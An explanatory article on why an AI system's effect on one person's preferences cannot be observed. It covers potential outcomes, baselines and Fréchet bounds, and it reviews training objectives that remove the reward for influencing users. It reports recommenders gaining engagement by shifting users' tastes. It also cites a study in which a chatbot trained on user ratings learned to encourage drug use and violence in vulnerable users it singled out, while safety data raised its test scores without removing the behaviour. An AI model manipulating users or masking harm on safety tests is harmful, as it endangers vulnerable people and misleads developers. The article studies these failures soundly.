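# Individual versus population-average effects of AI systems on human preference change

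## Why the effect of AI on one person's preferences cannot be observed

Recommender systems pick the posts, videos or articles that a person sees next, mostly based on what that person clicked before. What people see also changes what they later want, and conversations with a chatbot can do the same. AI safety researchers care about this because a system trained to keep users engaged may do well by shifting their tastes towards ones that are easier to satisfy. Some have proposed training objectives that would remove the reward for doing so. These objectives compare what a person came to want with what the same person would have wanted without the system's influence, but nobody can observe what the person would have wanted.

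Suppose Ana uses a video recommender, and her interest in political videos rises from 20 in January to 55 by the end of March, on a scale from 0 to 100. The recommender shows her many political videos in those three months, but there is also an election campaign, and her sister takes a job with one of the parties. We cannot tell from Ana's scores how much of the 35-point rise the recommender caused.

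### What a preference is in these models

Researchers cannot observe a person's preferences directly. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, describe a user's preferences at time t as a list of numbers, u_t, which assigns a value to every item the system could show. At each step the recommender offers a slate (a short list of items) and the user picks one. Researchers see the slates and the picks, but to infer u_t from them they have to assume a choice model, a rule for how preferences turn into choices. In their model, the chance of picking an item is proportional to the product of how common that kind of item is on the slate and the exponential of the item's value to the user.

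Suppose that in January half the videos on Ana's slates are political and she picks a political one 30 percent of the time. Her odds of picking one are 3 to 7, so under the rule the value of a political video is below that of any other video by the logarithm of 7/3, about 0.85. In March she picks political videos 60 percent of the time. If the slates are still evenly split, the value of political videos has risen to about 0.41 above the rest, and her taste has changed a good deal. But if the March slates hold seven political videos for every two others, the same 60 percent gives a value 0.85 below the rest, as in January. In that case her taste has not changed, and she picks more political videos because the recommender shows her more of them.

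Any claim that a person's preferences have changed depends on the choice model as well as on the person's clicks. In simulation, Carroll and colleagues used a somewhat wrong choice model and still predicted preferences about as well as exact inference did with full knowledge of how the preferences evolve. This is encouraging, but the researchers had specified the simulated users' preferences themselves. They also concede that preferences inferred from moment-to-moment choices are a poor guide to what a person wants in the long run.

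The later paper *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models changes in a person's whole "cognitive state", a broader notion that includes preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person evaluates what the AI system does. Evidence about this state could come from ratings, such as a thumbs-up on a chatbot's reply, as well as from clicks. The features the two models share give a working definition of preferences as a state that changes over time, governs how much a person values each option, and must be inferred from choices or ratings because researchers cannot see it directly. A policy is the rule by which an AI system decides what to show or say next, given the history so far. A preference trajectory is the sequence of a person's preferences over time under a given policy.

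### Two outcomes for each person, one of them missing

Even if Ana's measured score of 55 is exactly right, the recommender's effect on it is still unknown. Statisticians define this effect using potential outcomes, the values a variable would take for a person under each treatment the person could have received. Y(1) is Ana's score at the end of March with the recommender, and Y(0) is her score on the same date with some alternative, called the baseline. The individual effect is Y(1) − Y(0).

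Ana used the recommender, so Y(1) is 55. Her Y(0) is unobserved because she did not spend those three months without it. If it is 20, the recommender caused the whole rise. If it is 55, the campaign and the sister would have raised her interest just as much without the recommender. It could even be 65, in which case the recommender held her interest down. Something similar happened in a simulation reported in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (2023), where users who chose items by preference consumed extreme topics less than they would have with no recommender.

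In *Statistics and Causal Inference*, Holland (1986) defined the fundamental problem of causal inference as the impossibility of observing both potential outcomes for the same unit, and therefore the effect on that unit. Holland emphasized the word "observe" because people can still learn individual effects by adding assumptions. Someone who flicks a light switch feels sure what the room would have looked like otherwise, because rooms do not usually light up by themselves and the last flick does not affect the next one. Neither assumption is safe for human preferences, which can change on their own and can be altered by earlier exposure. For instance, comparing Ana's taste in March with her taste in January shows the effect of a recommender only if her taste would not have changed without it.

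Another way around the problem is to treat two identical units differently, which researchers can do with software. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) describes an experiment in which bots watched the same sequence of videos, so that YouTube's recommender had no basis for distinguishing them, and then followed different paths. Real users who had watched a burst of highly partisan videos went on to watch more partisan content than bots with the same viewing history that followed the algorithm's recommendations. This method separates what a recommender suggests from what people seek out, but it cannot supply Ana's missing score, because the bots copy a viewing history and have no preferences for the recommender to change.

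The table shows Ana and seven other invented users. A coin flip determined who got the recommender and who got the baseline, and the scores are from the end of March.

| User | Followed politics before? | Y(1), recommender | Y(0), baseline | Y(1) − Y(0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | no | 55 | ? | ? |
| Ben | no | ? | 30 | ? |
| Chloe | no | 45 | ? | ? |
| Dev | no | ? | 20 | ? |
| Emil | yes | 70 | ? | ? |
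| Farah | yes | ? | 75 | ? |
| Goran | yes | 80 | ? | ? |
| Hana | yes | ? | 65 | ? |

Half the outcome cells are empty, so every cell in the last column is empty too. The layout is valid only if one user's outcome does not depend on which treatment the other users get. This assumption would fail if, for example, Ana forwarded her videos to Ben.

### The baseline is part of the question

Y(0) has no meaning until the baseline is specified. Holland insisted that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause, and Carroll and colleagues, in their 2024 paper, say that anyone who claims an AI system influenced a person must answer the question "relative to what?". They use an inaction policy, which always does nothing, as their baseline. They assume that such a policy exists but grant that it can be hard to specify in practice.

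The baseline for measuring a recommender's effect is very hard to define. Removing all the videos from an app would make it a different product, and showing any videos requires putting them in some order. Carroll and colleagues report that the chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, is perhaps the most common baseline in research on whether social media algorithms amplify certain content. Other studies compare against a different recommender, random recommendations, or no platform. For a chatbot, the baseline could be a search engine, last year's model, or no chatbot.

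The choice of comparison can change the answer by a lot. Say Ana reached 55 with the recommender and would have reached 40 with a chronological feed, 30 with random videos and 22 without the platform. Then the recommender's effect on her is 15, 25 or 33 points. All three figures are correct, and more data would not bring them closer together, because each compares the recommender with a different alternative. A regulator deciding whether to require a chronological option needs the 15-point figure, while a parent deciding whether to delete the app needs the 33-point figure.

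Random recommendations still influence people, although they are an appealing baseline because they seem to remove the system's purposes. Carroll and colleagues (2022) use them to define "natural preference shifts", as a practical substitute for the ideal of a user who could see all the available content and take it in unaided. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) simulated a recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, assuming that users grow more interested in whatever they see. Preferences drifted even when a completely random policy picked the articles. An effect measured against a random baseline therefore excludes any influence that random recommendations also have.

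Using Ana's own preferences on January 20 as the baseline does not avoid the choice, because it assumes that they would have stayed frozen without the recommender. Any effect of the election campaign is then attributed to the recommender. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues used initial preferences as one baseline but called it very crude, because people routinely change what they want for reasons of their own. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to simulate how preferences would evolve under a trusted default policy, where a good enough simulation exists. They treat a frozen state as a fallback for cases where designers expect relatively little change.

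### What randomization recovers

Although every entry in the last column of the table is missing, its average is within reach. The average effect is the mean of the individual effects in a population. With E[ ] for the mean over everyone in that population,

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)].

The two sides are equal because subtracting person by person and then averaging gives the same result as averaging each column and then subtracting. But computing the left side requires both outcomes from every person, while computing the right side requires only the mean of each column, and different people can supply the data for each mean.

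The coin flip justifies the substitution. Because it assigns people independently of their potential outcomes, the users who got the recommender are a random sample of the whole Y(1) column, including its empty cells, and their mean estimates the column's mean. Likewise, the baseline users' mean estimates the mean of the Y(0) column. In the table, the recommender users average 62.5 and the baseline users 47.5, so the estimated average effect is 15 points. Eight people are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the calculation is the same for eight million.

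Without random assignment, comparing treated and untreated people can be badly misleading. In *A First Course in Causal Inference*, Ding (2023) simulates 500 patients for whom a treatment is harmful on average, with an average effect near −0.5. A "perfect doctor", who knows how the treatment would affect each patient, gives it only to those it will not hurt. The treated patients then score 2.17 points higher than the untreated ones, so the treatment appears beneficial. When a doctor assigns the treatment by coin flip instead, the difference is −0.55, close to the true average effect. Users who seek out a political feed are more like the perfect doctor's patients than the randomly assigned ones, because they already differed from other users before they saw the feed.

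A conditional average effect is the average effect among people who share the same measured characteristics. Among the four users who did not previously follow politics, the recommender group averages 50 and the baseline group 25, an effect of 25 points. Among the four who did follow politics, the averages are 75 and 70, an effect of 5. Ana did not follow politics, so 25 is a better guess for her than the overall average of 15, but it is still a guess. If the score in her empty cell were 30 and the score in Chloe's were 20, the recommender would have moved each of them by 25 points. If the two scores were swapped, it would have moved Ana by 35 and Chloe by 15. The observed scores and the averages are the same in both cases, so we cannot tell from them which is correct.

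Statisticians call a quantity identified when the data from an ideal study of unlimited size would determine it uniquely, given stated assumptions. Randomization identifies the average effect and the conditional average effects, but not Ana's individual effect. Adding users makes the estimate of an average more precise, but it does not fill Ana's empty cell, because each new user also has an empty cell. Van Buuren, in the textbook section *8.2 Problem of causal inference*, states that at least half of the information needed for individual effects is missing, and this is true at any sample size.

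How much this limitation matters depends on how the average effect will be used. Holland's example is a state education director who must pick one reading programme for all the state's first graders and can reasonably rely on the average. But if effects vary widely, the average may be irrelevant to a particular child, however carefully it was estimated. Effects can vary so much that the average is misleading about the typical case. Ding asks readers to find an example in which the average effect is positive but fewer than half the people benefit. Effects of +70, −5 and −5 on three people meet this condition, since the average is +20 but two of the three are worse off.

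### Predicting, intervening, and asking about the same person

Platforms can use their enormous records of behaviour to forecast it well without knowing what their systems do to each user. Forecasting Ana's April clicks from her clicks up to March requires only what Holland calls associational inference, the study of how variables are related in a population. If people with her history usually watch more politics the following month, a forecast that she will do the same will be good, whether the cause is the recommender, the campaign or her sister.

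Deciding what to do with the recommender also requires knowing how interested in politics users like Ana would be, on average, if the platform moved them to a chronological feed. This average describes the result of an intervention, so a randomized experiment can estimate it. In the table, it is 25 for people who did not follow politics before.

The question about Ana that opened this section is different: where would she have ended on the baseline, with the same sister and in the same election? She used the recommender and ended at 55. The 25 does not settle the question, because we also know that she scored above the recommender average of 50 for people like her. Perhaps she takes to politics easily and would have scored above average on the baseline too, say 30. Or perhaps she is unusually open to a recommender's suggestions and would have stayed at 20 without one. The recommender's effect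 on her would be 25 points in the first case and 35 in the second, and the experiment is consistent with both.

Definitions of influence differ in whether they compare probability distributions or two possible trajectories of the same person. Carroll and colleagues, in 2024, say that a policy influences a person if it changes the probability distribution of preference trajectories relative to inaction. This definition does not pair the trajectory a person lived through with the one the same person would otherwise have had. Farquhar and colleagues build that pairing into the objective, so that training scores the system's actions using preferences from a trajectory the user never lived through.

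## Training objectives that subtract an agent's influence on its users

Engineers often train a recommender to maximize engagement, such as clicks or minutes watched, over weeks or months. What a user clicks in March depends on what she wants then, which depends partly on what the recommender showed her in January. Training for the long-run total therefore favours January recommendations that leave her with tastes the platform can easily satisfy. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues gave two reasons why some tastes lead to more engagement than others. The platform may have more content that suits them, and users with a strong preference for one kind of content may engage more than users with a mild one. The recommender can change users' tastes in this way without anyone at the company intending it, and an ordinary engagement objective does nothing to discourage the change.

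### How changing a user can raise the reward

Carroll and colleagues formalized the problem in 2024 as a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process is the standard model of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). At each step, the system observes a state and takes an action, the state changes with probabilities that depend on both, and a fixed reward function scores the result. The dynamic-reward version adds the person's cognitive state, θ_t, which the system's actions can change from step to step. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, so the same recommendation to the same person can score well in one cognitive state and badly in another.

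Designers then have to choose which of the person's reward functions should score each action. A recommender trained on engagement settles this by default, because a click at time t reflects what the person wants at time t. The system maximizes

R(s_0, a_0; θ_0) + R(s_1, a_1; θ_1) + R(s_2, a_2; θ_2) + …,

where s_t is the state of the world and a_t the system's action. Carroll and colleagues call this objective real-time reward.

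In one example, Bob dislikes conspiracy videos but would want more of them if he saw some. The first conspiracy video scores −100, because Bob judges it by his original preferences. Each later one scores +100, because he judges it by his new ones. A system that plans one or two steps ahead gains nothing by influencing Bob. If it plans three or more steps ahead, its best policy is to show him conspiracy videos all the time.

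They also proved a more general result for a person with two possible cognitive states, where only the system can move the person from the first state to the second and nothing can reverse the change. If the average reward per step is higher after the change than it could ever be without it, then changing the person is optimal for any system that plans far enough ahead.

Training systems to plan only a short way ahead can still leave them with an incentive to influence users, because some influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait raises engagement today and erodes the user's trust later, so a system that plans one step ahead will choose it even though a system with a longer horizon would avoid it. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

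Language models trained on their users' ratings can face the same incentive. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small chatbot model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In therapy-style conversations, it learned to encourage drug use and violence when the user was likely to reward encouragement. Even when only 2 percent of the users were vulnerable in this way, the model learned to recognize them from cues about their character and behaved appropriately with the others. A population average would almost hide such harm. If the chatbot moved each vulnerable user by 50 points on some scale and nobody else, the average effect would be one point.

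### The path-specific objective

Farquhar and colleagues wanted a remedy that did not require a reward function specifying which preferences users should have. They divide the system's environment into a robust part, which the system may influence in pursuit of reward, and a delicate part, which it should not use as a means to an end. A state is delicate if it is both hard to specify a reward for and vulnerable to deliberate manipulation. Political beliefs are a good candidate because people disagree on how to rank them and it may be unethical for a company to try. A user's loyalty to the platform can count as robust, assuming a company may fairly earn loyalty by giving good service.

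The method starts from a causal influence diagram, a graph whose nodes represent the system's actions, its rewards and the other relevant variables, and whose arrows represent causal influence. A recommender's graph contains a path from the slate to the user's later preferences and then to clicks, which allows an incentive to control those preferences. Farquhar and colleagues delete the arrows into later preferences from both the system's actions and the robust state. They include the robust state because an action could otherwise affect preferences indirectly, for instance by making Ana more loyal and so more exposed to the platform. They keep the arrows from preferences to clicks.

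Clicks in the modified graph still depend on preferences, so the training procedure needs a value for them. The path-specific objective uses the value they would have had under a default action. Write a for the action under consideration, ā for the default, Z for the user's preferences and U for the total reward. The objective is then

U(a, Z(ā), ε) − U(ā, Z(ā), ε).

Here ε is background noise, meaning all influences on the outcome that the graph does not show as variables. The second term is the same for every a, so only the first term, U(a, Z(ā), ε), matters when the system compares actions. The first term is a nested counterfactual, an outcome under one action with another variable held at the value it would have had under a different action. Statisticians often write it as Y(1, M(0)).

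The formula uses the same ε throughout, which for Ana includes the election campaign and her sister's new job. Z(ā) is therefore the score Ana herself would have had in March under the default, with those events unchanged, and not the average score of people like her.

To simplify, suppose the recommender chooses once, for the whole three months, between a mostly political programme and a mostly cooking one, and only a single click at the end of March counts. Ana's probability of clicking on a political video is her interest score in percent, and her probability of clicking on a cooking video is always 40 percent. The political programme would raise her score to 55, so ordinary training selects it. The path-specific objective replaces the 55 with her score under the default. If that score is 20, the objective selects the cooking programme, but if it is 50, because the campaign would have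 drawn her in anyway, it selects the political one. So the choice depends on Ana's score under the default, which is the empty cell in her row of the table.

Experiments alone do not identify this quantity when actions have effects over more than one time step, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, so designers have to use a stand-in for Z(ā). They suggest three:

- A policy baseline simulates how the user's preferences would evolve from their current value under a trusted policy, such as random recommendations.
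- A state baseline applies an assumed rule for how preferences normally change, without simulating any policy.
- A fixed state keeps the current preferences as they are.

Ana's score in January was 20. The fixed state would also use 20 for March, and a state baseline might add ten points because it is an election year. A policy baseline would draw a score from those the simulation produces for users who start where Ana did.

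Even the policy baseline, which Farquhar and colleagues prefer, in practice replaces Ana's own counterfactual with a draw from people who resemble her. Their definition keeps Ana's own ε, while the policy baseline draws from a distribution that depends only on the current state. The score it supplies could therefore belong to someone who matched Ana in January but whose sister never went into politics.

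### What agents trained this way do

Farquhar and colleagues tested the fixed state in a small example where an agent must reach an ice cream before it melts. The agent earns a reward of 1 for taking the long path and 10 for taking the short path, but a person is blocking the short path. The agent can push the person into a river, which earns no reward itself but clears the way. An ordinary agent pushes the person and then takes the short path, earning 10 in total.

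In the path-specific version, the person's position is the delicate state. Training scores every action as if the person were still on the path, so the agent gains nothing by barging and takes the long way round for a reward of 1. As a check that this was the behaviour they wanted, the researchers also scored both agents with an 11-point penalty for barging. The ordinary agent then gets −1, while the path-specific agent still gets 1. The penalty is easy to specify in this example, but the method is meant for cases such as political beliefs, where nobody knows what to penalise.

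The agent deliberately takes the short path if the person ends up in the river by accident. This happened when the researchers made it act at random 10 percent of the time, so that it sometimes barged without having chosen to. Its average reward rose to 1.43, and its score with the fine included fell to 0.9. Farquhar and colleagues think this flexibility is often desirable. Similarly, if a run of slates happens to make Ana keen on politics, the recommender takes her new taste as given in its next decision. The objective removes the reward for planning the change, but the system can still gain reward from a change that has already happened.

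Their second test used the simulated recommender whose users grow more interested in whatever they see. A population of small neural networks learned to predict what users would click on, and every ten steps copies of the best networks replaced the worst. This selection favoured networks whose users had become more active and more predictable. The researchers treated preferences as delicate and loyalty as robust, and changed only the score used for selection. They calculated this score with one of three stand-ins for the users' actual preferences: their initial preferences, the preferences they would have had under random recommendations, or preferences that drifted slightly towards each user's favourite topic. They could calculate these alternatives because they had written the rule for how the simulated preferences changed.

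Over 100 runs, all three stand-ins reduced the drift in preferences by similar amounts, though the policy baseline reduced it slightly more than the others. Accuracy stayed about the same, loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15 percent longer. But preferences still drifted, as they did under random recommendations. An accurate recommender caused faster drift than a random one because it showed users the same topic more often.

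The path-specific objective removes an incentive to change preferences, but it does not guarantee that preferences will stay the same. It makes a system safe only if the delicate state, here the user's preferences, is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right places but survives rough handling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already meet attempts at persuasion from many directions. They also note that a recommender could radicalize users without any incentive to do so, if the content that most interests them also happens to be radicalizing.

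### The penalty on preference shifts

The proposal that Carroll and colleagues made in 2022 keeps the ordinary engagement reward and adds a penalty for moving users away from preferences that the designers consider safe. The chosen item x_t, like the user's preferences u_t, is a list of numbers. The engagement from an item is x_t·u_t, the sum of the products of matching entries. The penalty for a preference trajectory is

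E[x_t·u_t] − E[x_t·u_t^safe],

added up over time. This is the gap between how much users value their chosen items under the preferences they developed and how much they would value the same items under the safe preferences.

There are two candidates for the safe preferences: the user's initial preferences, u_0, and those the user would have developed under random recommendations, u_t^rnd. Subtracting a weighted penalty for each from engagement, and rescaling, gives the objective

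E[x_t·u_t] + ν_1 E[x_t·u_0] + ν_2 E[x_t·u_t^rnd],

where ν_1 and ν_2 set the importance of each comparison. Carroll and colleagues gave all three terms equal weight, which is equivalent to subtracting a third of each penalty from engagement. The recommender earns most from items that Ana likes now, liked in January and would have liked after three months of random videos.

The term with u_0 combines what Ana picks in March with what she wanted in January. She actually made those choices and had those preferences, so researchers with a good choice model can estimate both from her own records. The term with u_t^rnd combines what she picks under the trained policy with what she would have wanted under random recommendations, but she can experience only one of these conditions over the same period.

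An average over users does not solve this problem. To see why, take x and u as single numbers and write each person's value as the population mean plus a deviation, so that x = E[x] + x′ and u = E[u] + u′. Then

x·u = E[x]·E[u] + E[x]·u′ + x′·E[u] + x′·u′.

The deviations average to zero across people, so the two middle terms vanish in the average, leaving

E[x·u] = E[x]·E[u] + E[x′·u′].

The last term is the covariance of x and u across people. If x and u are lists of numbers, it is the sum of the covariances of their matching entries.

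An experiment can estimate E[x] from people who use the trained recommender and E[u] from people who get random recommendations. To estimate the covariance of x and u, researchers would need to know whether the people who pick political videos under the trained recommender would also have been keen on politics under random recommendations.

The covariance can determine the whole result. Suppose there are two tastes, politics (coded +1) and cooking (coded −1), and the items have the same codes. Under the trained recommender, half the users pick politics and half pick cooking. Under random recommendations, half would have wanted politics and half cooking. The table shows two cases consistent with these facts.

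| Users | Item picked, x | Taste under random recommendations, u, if the recommender follows tastes | x·u | Taste under random recommendations, u, if the recommender reverses tastes | x·u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Other half | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 |

A recommender that gives all its users what they would have wanted anyway gets the best possible score, +1, and one that turns cooks into political enthusiasts and vice versa gets the worst, −1. E[x] and E[u] are zero in both cases, and an experiment would give the same data however many users it included. Intermediate pairings can produce any score in between. To choose among the pairings, Carroll and colleagues rely on a model of how users' preferences evolve.

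### What the penalty achieved in simulation

The researchers tested the penalty on simulated users whose preferences were directions on a circle. An item that points the same way as the user's preferences earns 1 per step, and one that points the opposite way earns −1. Users' preferences started near 130 degrees, and random recommendations drew most of them towards 80. The researchers made users' choices most predictable when their preferences were near 270 degrees, nearly opposite 80, so that a recommender could earn more engagement by moving them there.

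The table gives the recommenders' total scores when the researchers used the true rules of preference change for both training and evaluation. A myopic recommender considers only the next step.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value under initial preferences | Value under random-recommendation preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
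| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender earned the most engagement, but with items that its users would on balance have disliked if they had been getting random recommendations. The penalty reduced its engagement by about 30 percent and raised the sum from 6.33 to 16.05. The penalized recommender had been trained to maximize that sum, so the increase mainly shows that the training worked. Whether its users were better off depends on whether initial preferences and random recommendations are good standards for judging a recommender.

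A real company would not know the true rules of preference change, so the researchers repeated the training with a user model learned from records of slates and choices. Evaluated with the true rules, the penalized long-horizon recommender scored 15.52 in total and the unpenalized one scored 3.36. Evaluated with the learned model, they scored 15.15 and 7.17. The ranking was still correct, but the unpenalized recommender received more than twice its true score. A designer would most need to catch that recommender, and an overestimate this large could make a harmful system look tolerable.

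### Eight notions of alignment and what they require

In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues compared eight answers to the question of which preferences should count when a person's preferences change. Some use as their baseline what would happen if the agent did not act. The table sorts the answers by how much information about this baseline each one requires.

| Notion | Preferences that score an action | What it requires about inaction | Main weakness |
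|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that moment | Nothing | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | Nothing | Gives even more scope for influence |
| Initial reward | Those the person had at the start | Nothing | Can lock early preferences in |
| Myopic reward | Current ones, for one step only | Nothing | Allows clickbait and limits planning |
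| Privileged reward | A set that designers judge correct | Nothing | Someone has to decide what is correct |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person might have had under inaction, weighted by probability | Distribution of preferences at each time | Rules out improving on the natural course |
| Constrained real-time reward | Current ones, if the policy leaves the distribution of trajectories unchanged | Distribution of whole preference trajectories | Often permits little besides inaction |
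| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have | Expected reward of inaction under each of them | Often permits only inaction |

ParetoUD stands for Pareto-efficient unambiguous desirability. A policy meets this standard if it scores at least as high as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have, and if no other policy that does so scores higher under one of those functions and at least as high under all the others.

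Five of the eight notions don't require a counterfactual trajectory. The other three require distributions or expected values under inaction, but they don't require pairing a person's actual trajectory with the one the same person would have had under inaction. If researchers could measure preferences well enough, they could in principle estimate these distributions and expected values for a whole population by running an experiment with an inaction group.

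Carroll and colleagues list both of the 2022 proposals as implicitly similar to the natural shifts reward, but dropping the pairing makes a difference. In the example with two taste types, suppose half the population would want politics under inaction and half would want cooking. If designers use this population distribution, the natural shifts reward averages +1 and −1 equally for every item, so a recommender that follows users' tastes and one that reverses them both score zero. The constrained real-time reward can fail in the same way. If all the users start out alike, reversing their eventual tastes leaves the distribution of trajectories unchanged, so the reversal satisfies the constraint.

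These failures come from applying the formulas to a population. Carroll and colleagues wrote their model for a single person. In that case, the distribution under inaction covers the ways Ana's own spring might have gone without the system, which would distinguish her from users with different tendencies. But a platform can observe at most one trajectory from Ana, so it would have to estimate her distribution from people who resemble her.

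Even an agent that knew exactly how a user's preferences would develop without it could still influence the user in unwanted ways. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but would come to hate the life. He would try to become one only if an AI assistant motivated him. If the assistant scores its actions by his initial preferences, it will push him into poetry and keep him there, although this loses 10 points per step when scored by his later preferences. The natural shifts reward leads to the same result, because his ambition would have survived if the assistant had done nothing.

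### Later proposals and work on language models

The path-specific objective and the preference-shift penalty both date from 2022, and their authors tested them on simulated users of recommenders. A more recent proposal needs less information about each person. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on the dynamic-reward model and would limit how far an AI system may move a person's preferences. Their limit on influence is

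d(E[θ_t under the policy], E[θ_t under the baseline]) ≤ δ at every time t,

where d is a measure of distance and δ the largest permitted gap. A second limit caps the sum of these gaps over time. The baseline can vary with the setting, so that designers might compare an educational system with a human tutor instead of with no intervention.

The formula takes expectations before it measures the distance, so it requires only averages. If designers apply it to a population, a recommender that pushes everyone towards politics will reach its limit, but one that swaps the two taste types will register no change, because the average taste is zero before and after. Kanwal and Tran present the framework as a sketch, without experiments, and leave the distance measure, the limits and the choice of baseline open.

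Williams and colleagues tried two remedies for language models that target what the chatbot writes, without using counterfactual preferences or estimating how much the chatbot changed a user. Mixing safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's results on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using another language model to filter problematic conversations out of the training data worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led the chatbot to learn subtler manipulation.

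*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes a way to measure such changes in human participants. The researchers record whether the belief grew stronger in people who started out neutral or already leaning towards the model's goal, and whether it flipped in people who started out opposed. For each outcome, they report a group-level odds ratio comparing participants who talked to a model with those who read static flip cards instead. Like the rise in Ana's score, a recorded flip is a change over time and does not show the model's effect on that person. A developer could use the odds ratio to compare two chatbots, but not to calculate the path-specific reward for one conversation with one user.

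## What a randomized experiment reveals and what it leaves undetermined

Suppose a platform assigns users by coin flip either to its recommender or to a baseline of random recommendations, and asks them three months later whether they favour political videos. If 40 percent of the baseline group and 50 percent of the recommender group do, the average effect is an increase of 10 percentage points. The platform may also want to know how many users the recommender turned away from political videos, meaning those who would favour them under the baseline but not under the recommender. That share could be anything from zero to 40 percent, even if the platform could experiment on an unlimited number of users.

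### Two distributions and a missing pairing

The experiment determines two marginal distributions, one of answers with the recommender and one of answers with the baseline. The joint distribution gives the shares of people who would favour politics in both conditions, in neither, only with the recommender, and only with the baseline. The experiment doesn't observe these shares directly because each user answers under only one condition.

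The table shows three populations of 100 people that would all produce the same experimental results.

| Would favour politics | Nobody turned away | Answers unrelated | As many as possible turned away |
|---|---|---|---|
| In both conditions | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Only with the recommender (won over) | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| Only with the baseline (turned away) | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| In neither condition | 50 | 30 | 10 |
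| Total changed in either direction | 10 | 50 | 90 |

In every column, 40 of the 100 people favour politics with the baseline and 50 with the recommender. In the left column, the recommender leads ten more people to favour politics and changes nobody else's answer. In the middle column, knowing a person's answer in one condition doesn't help predict their answer in the other. In the right column, the recommender changes 90 people's answers.

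Even with monthly surveys of users, the experiment would determine the distribution of whole preference trajectories under each policy, but not which trajectory under one policy belongs to the same person as a given trajectory under the other.

A change in the distribution of scores does not show how much each person's score changed. If the median interest score is 45 with the baseline and 50 with the recommender, the median has risen by 5 points, but a typical person's score may not have. *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of the Treatment Effect* (Melnychuk, Feuerriegel and van der Schaar, 2024) illustrates the difference with two models of the same treatment. In one model, people who would score high without the treatment also score high with it, while in the other they score low with it. Both models have an average effect of about 2.34, and no randomized trial could distinguish between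 them.

### Where the limits of 0 and 40 percent come from

Let h be the share of users whom the recommender turns away. Of the 40 percent who favour politics with the baseline, those it does not turn away favour politics in both conditions:

share in both conditions = 0.4 − h.

The rest of the 50 percent who favour politics with the recommender must be people it won over:

share won over = 0.5 − (0.4 − h) = 0.1 + h.

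All four shares add up to 1, which leaves

share in neither condition = 0.5 − h.

No share can be negative, so h lies between 0 and 0.4. The share of people whose answer changes in either direction is h + (0.1 + h), or 0.1 + 2h, which lies between 10 and 90 percent. Knowing h would determine the whole joint distribution, but the experiment does not provide its value.

The same reasoning works for any two events A and B if we know their separate probabilities. It gives the Fréchet bounds, also called Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds:

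max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)).

Here A is favouring politics with the baseline, which has probability 0.4, and B is not favouring it with the recommender, which has probability 0.5. The lower bound is above zero only when A and B are so common that they must overlap. For example, if 80 percent of users favoured politics with the baseline and 50 percent with the recommender, the recommender must have stopped at least 30 percent of users from favouring it.

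These bounds are sharp, meaning the tightest possible without further information. For every value between them, some population with that value would produce the same data.

*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) defines the "fraction negatively affected" as the share of people whose own outcome is worse under the treatment than under the alternative. If favouring politics counts as the better outcome, this is the share turned away from politics. Kallus applies the idea to the experiments that online platforms run before they change a product. If half the users click with either version, the change may have affected nobody, or it may have made half the users start clicking and the other half stop. Kallus therefore argues that a change with zero average effect cannot be called harmless, although researchers dispute how much weight unobservable individual harm should have in a decision. An interest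 in politics is not clearly better or worse than an interest in cooking, so for preferences the share changed in either direction may matter more, and the experiment leaves that share even less certain.

### What users' characteristics add

Information the platform recorded about its users before the experiment can tighten the bounds, for example when half the users are new, half are long-standing, and the two groups respond differently.

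| Users | Favour politics with baseline | Favour politics with recommender | Average effect | Share turned away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 20% | 60% | +40 points | 0 to 20% |
| Long-standing | 60% | 40% | −20 points | 20 to 60% |
| All | 40% | 50% | +10 points | 10 to 40% |

Among the long-standing users, 60 percent favour politics with the baseline and 60 percent do not favour it with the recommender. Those figures add up to 120 percent, so at least 20 percent of the group must favour politics with the baseline but not with the recommender. Averaging over the two equal groups, the platform now knows that its recommender turned at least 10 percent of all users away from politics, and that it changed the preferences of at least 30 percent in one direction or the other.

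The upper bound is still 40 percent. In each group, as in the whole population, the recommender cannot turn more people away from politics than would have favoured it with the baseline, and no other limit is stricter. That limit is 20 percent in one group and 60 percent in the other, which average to 40 percent.

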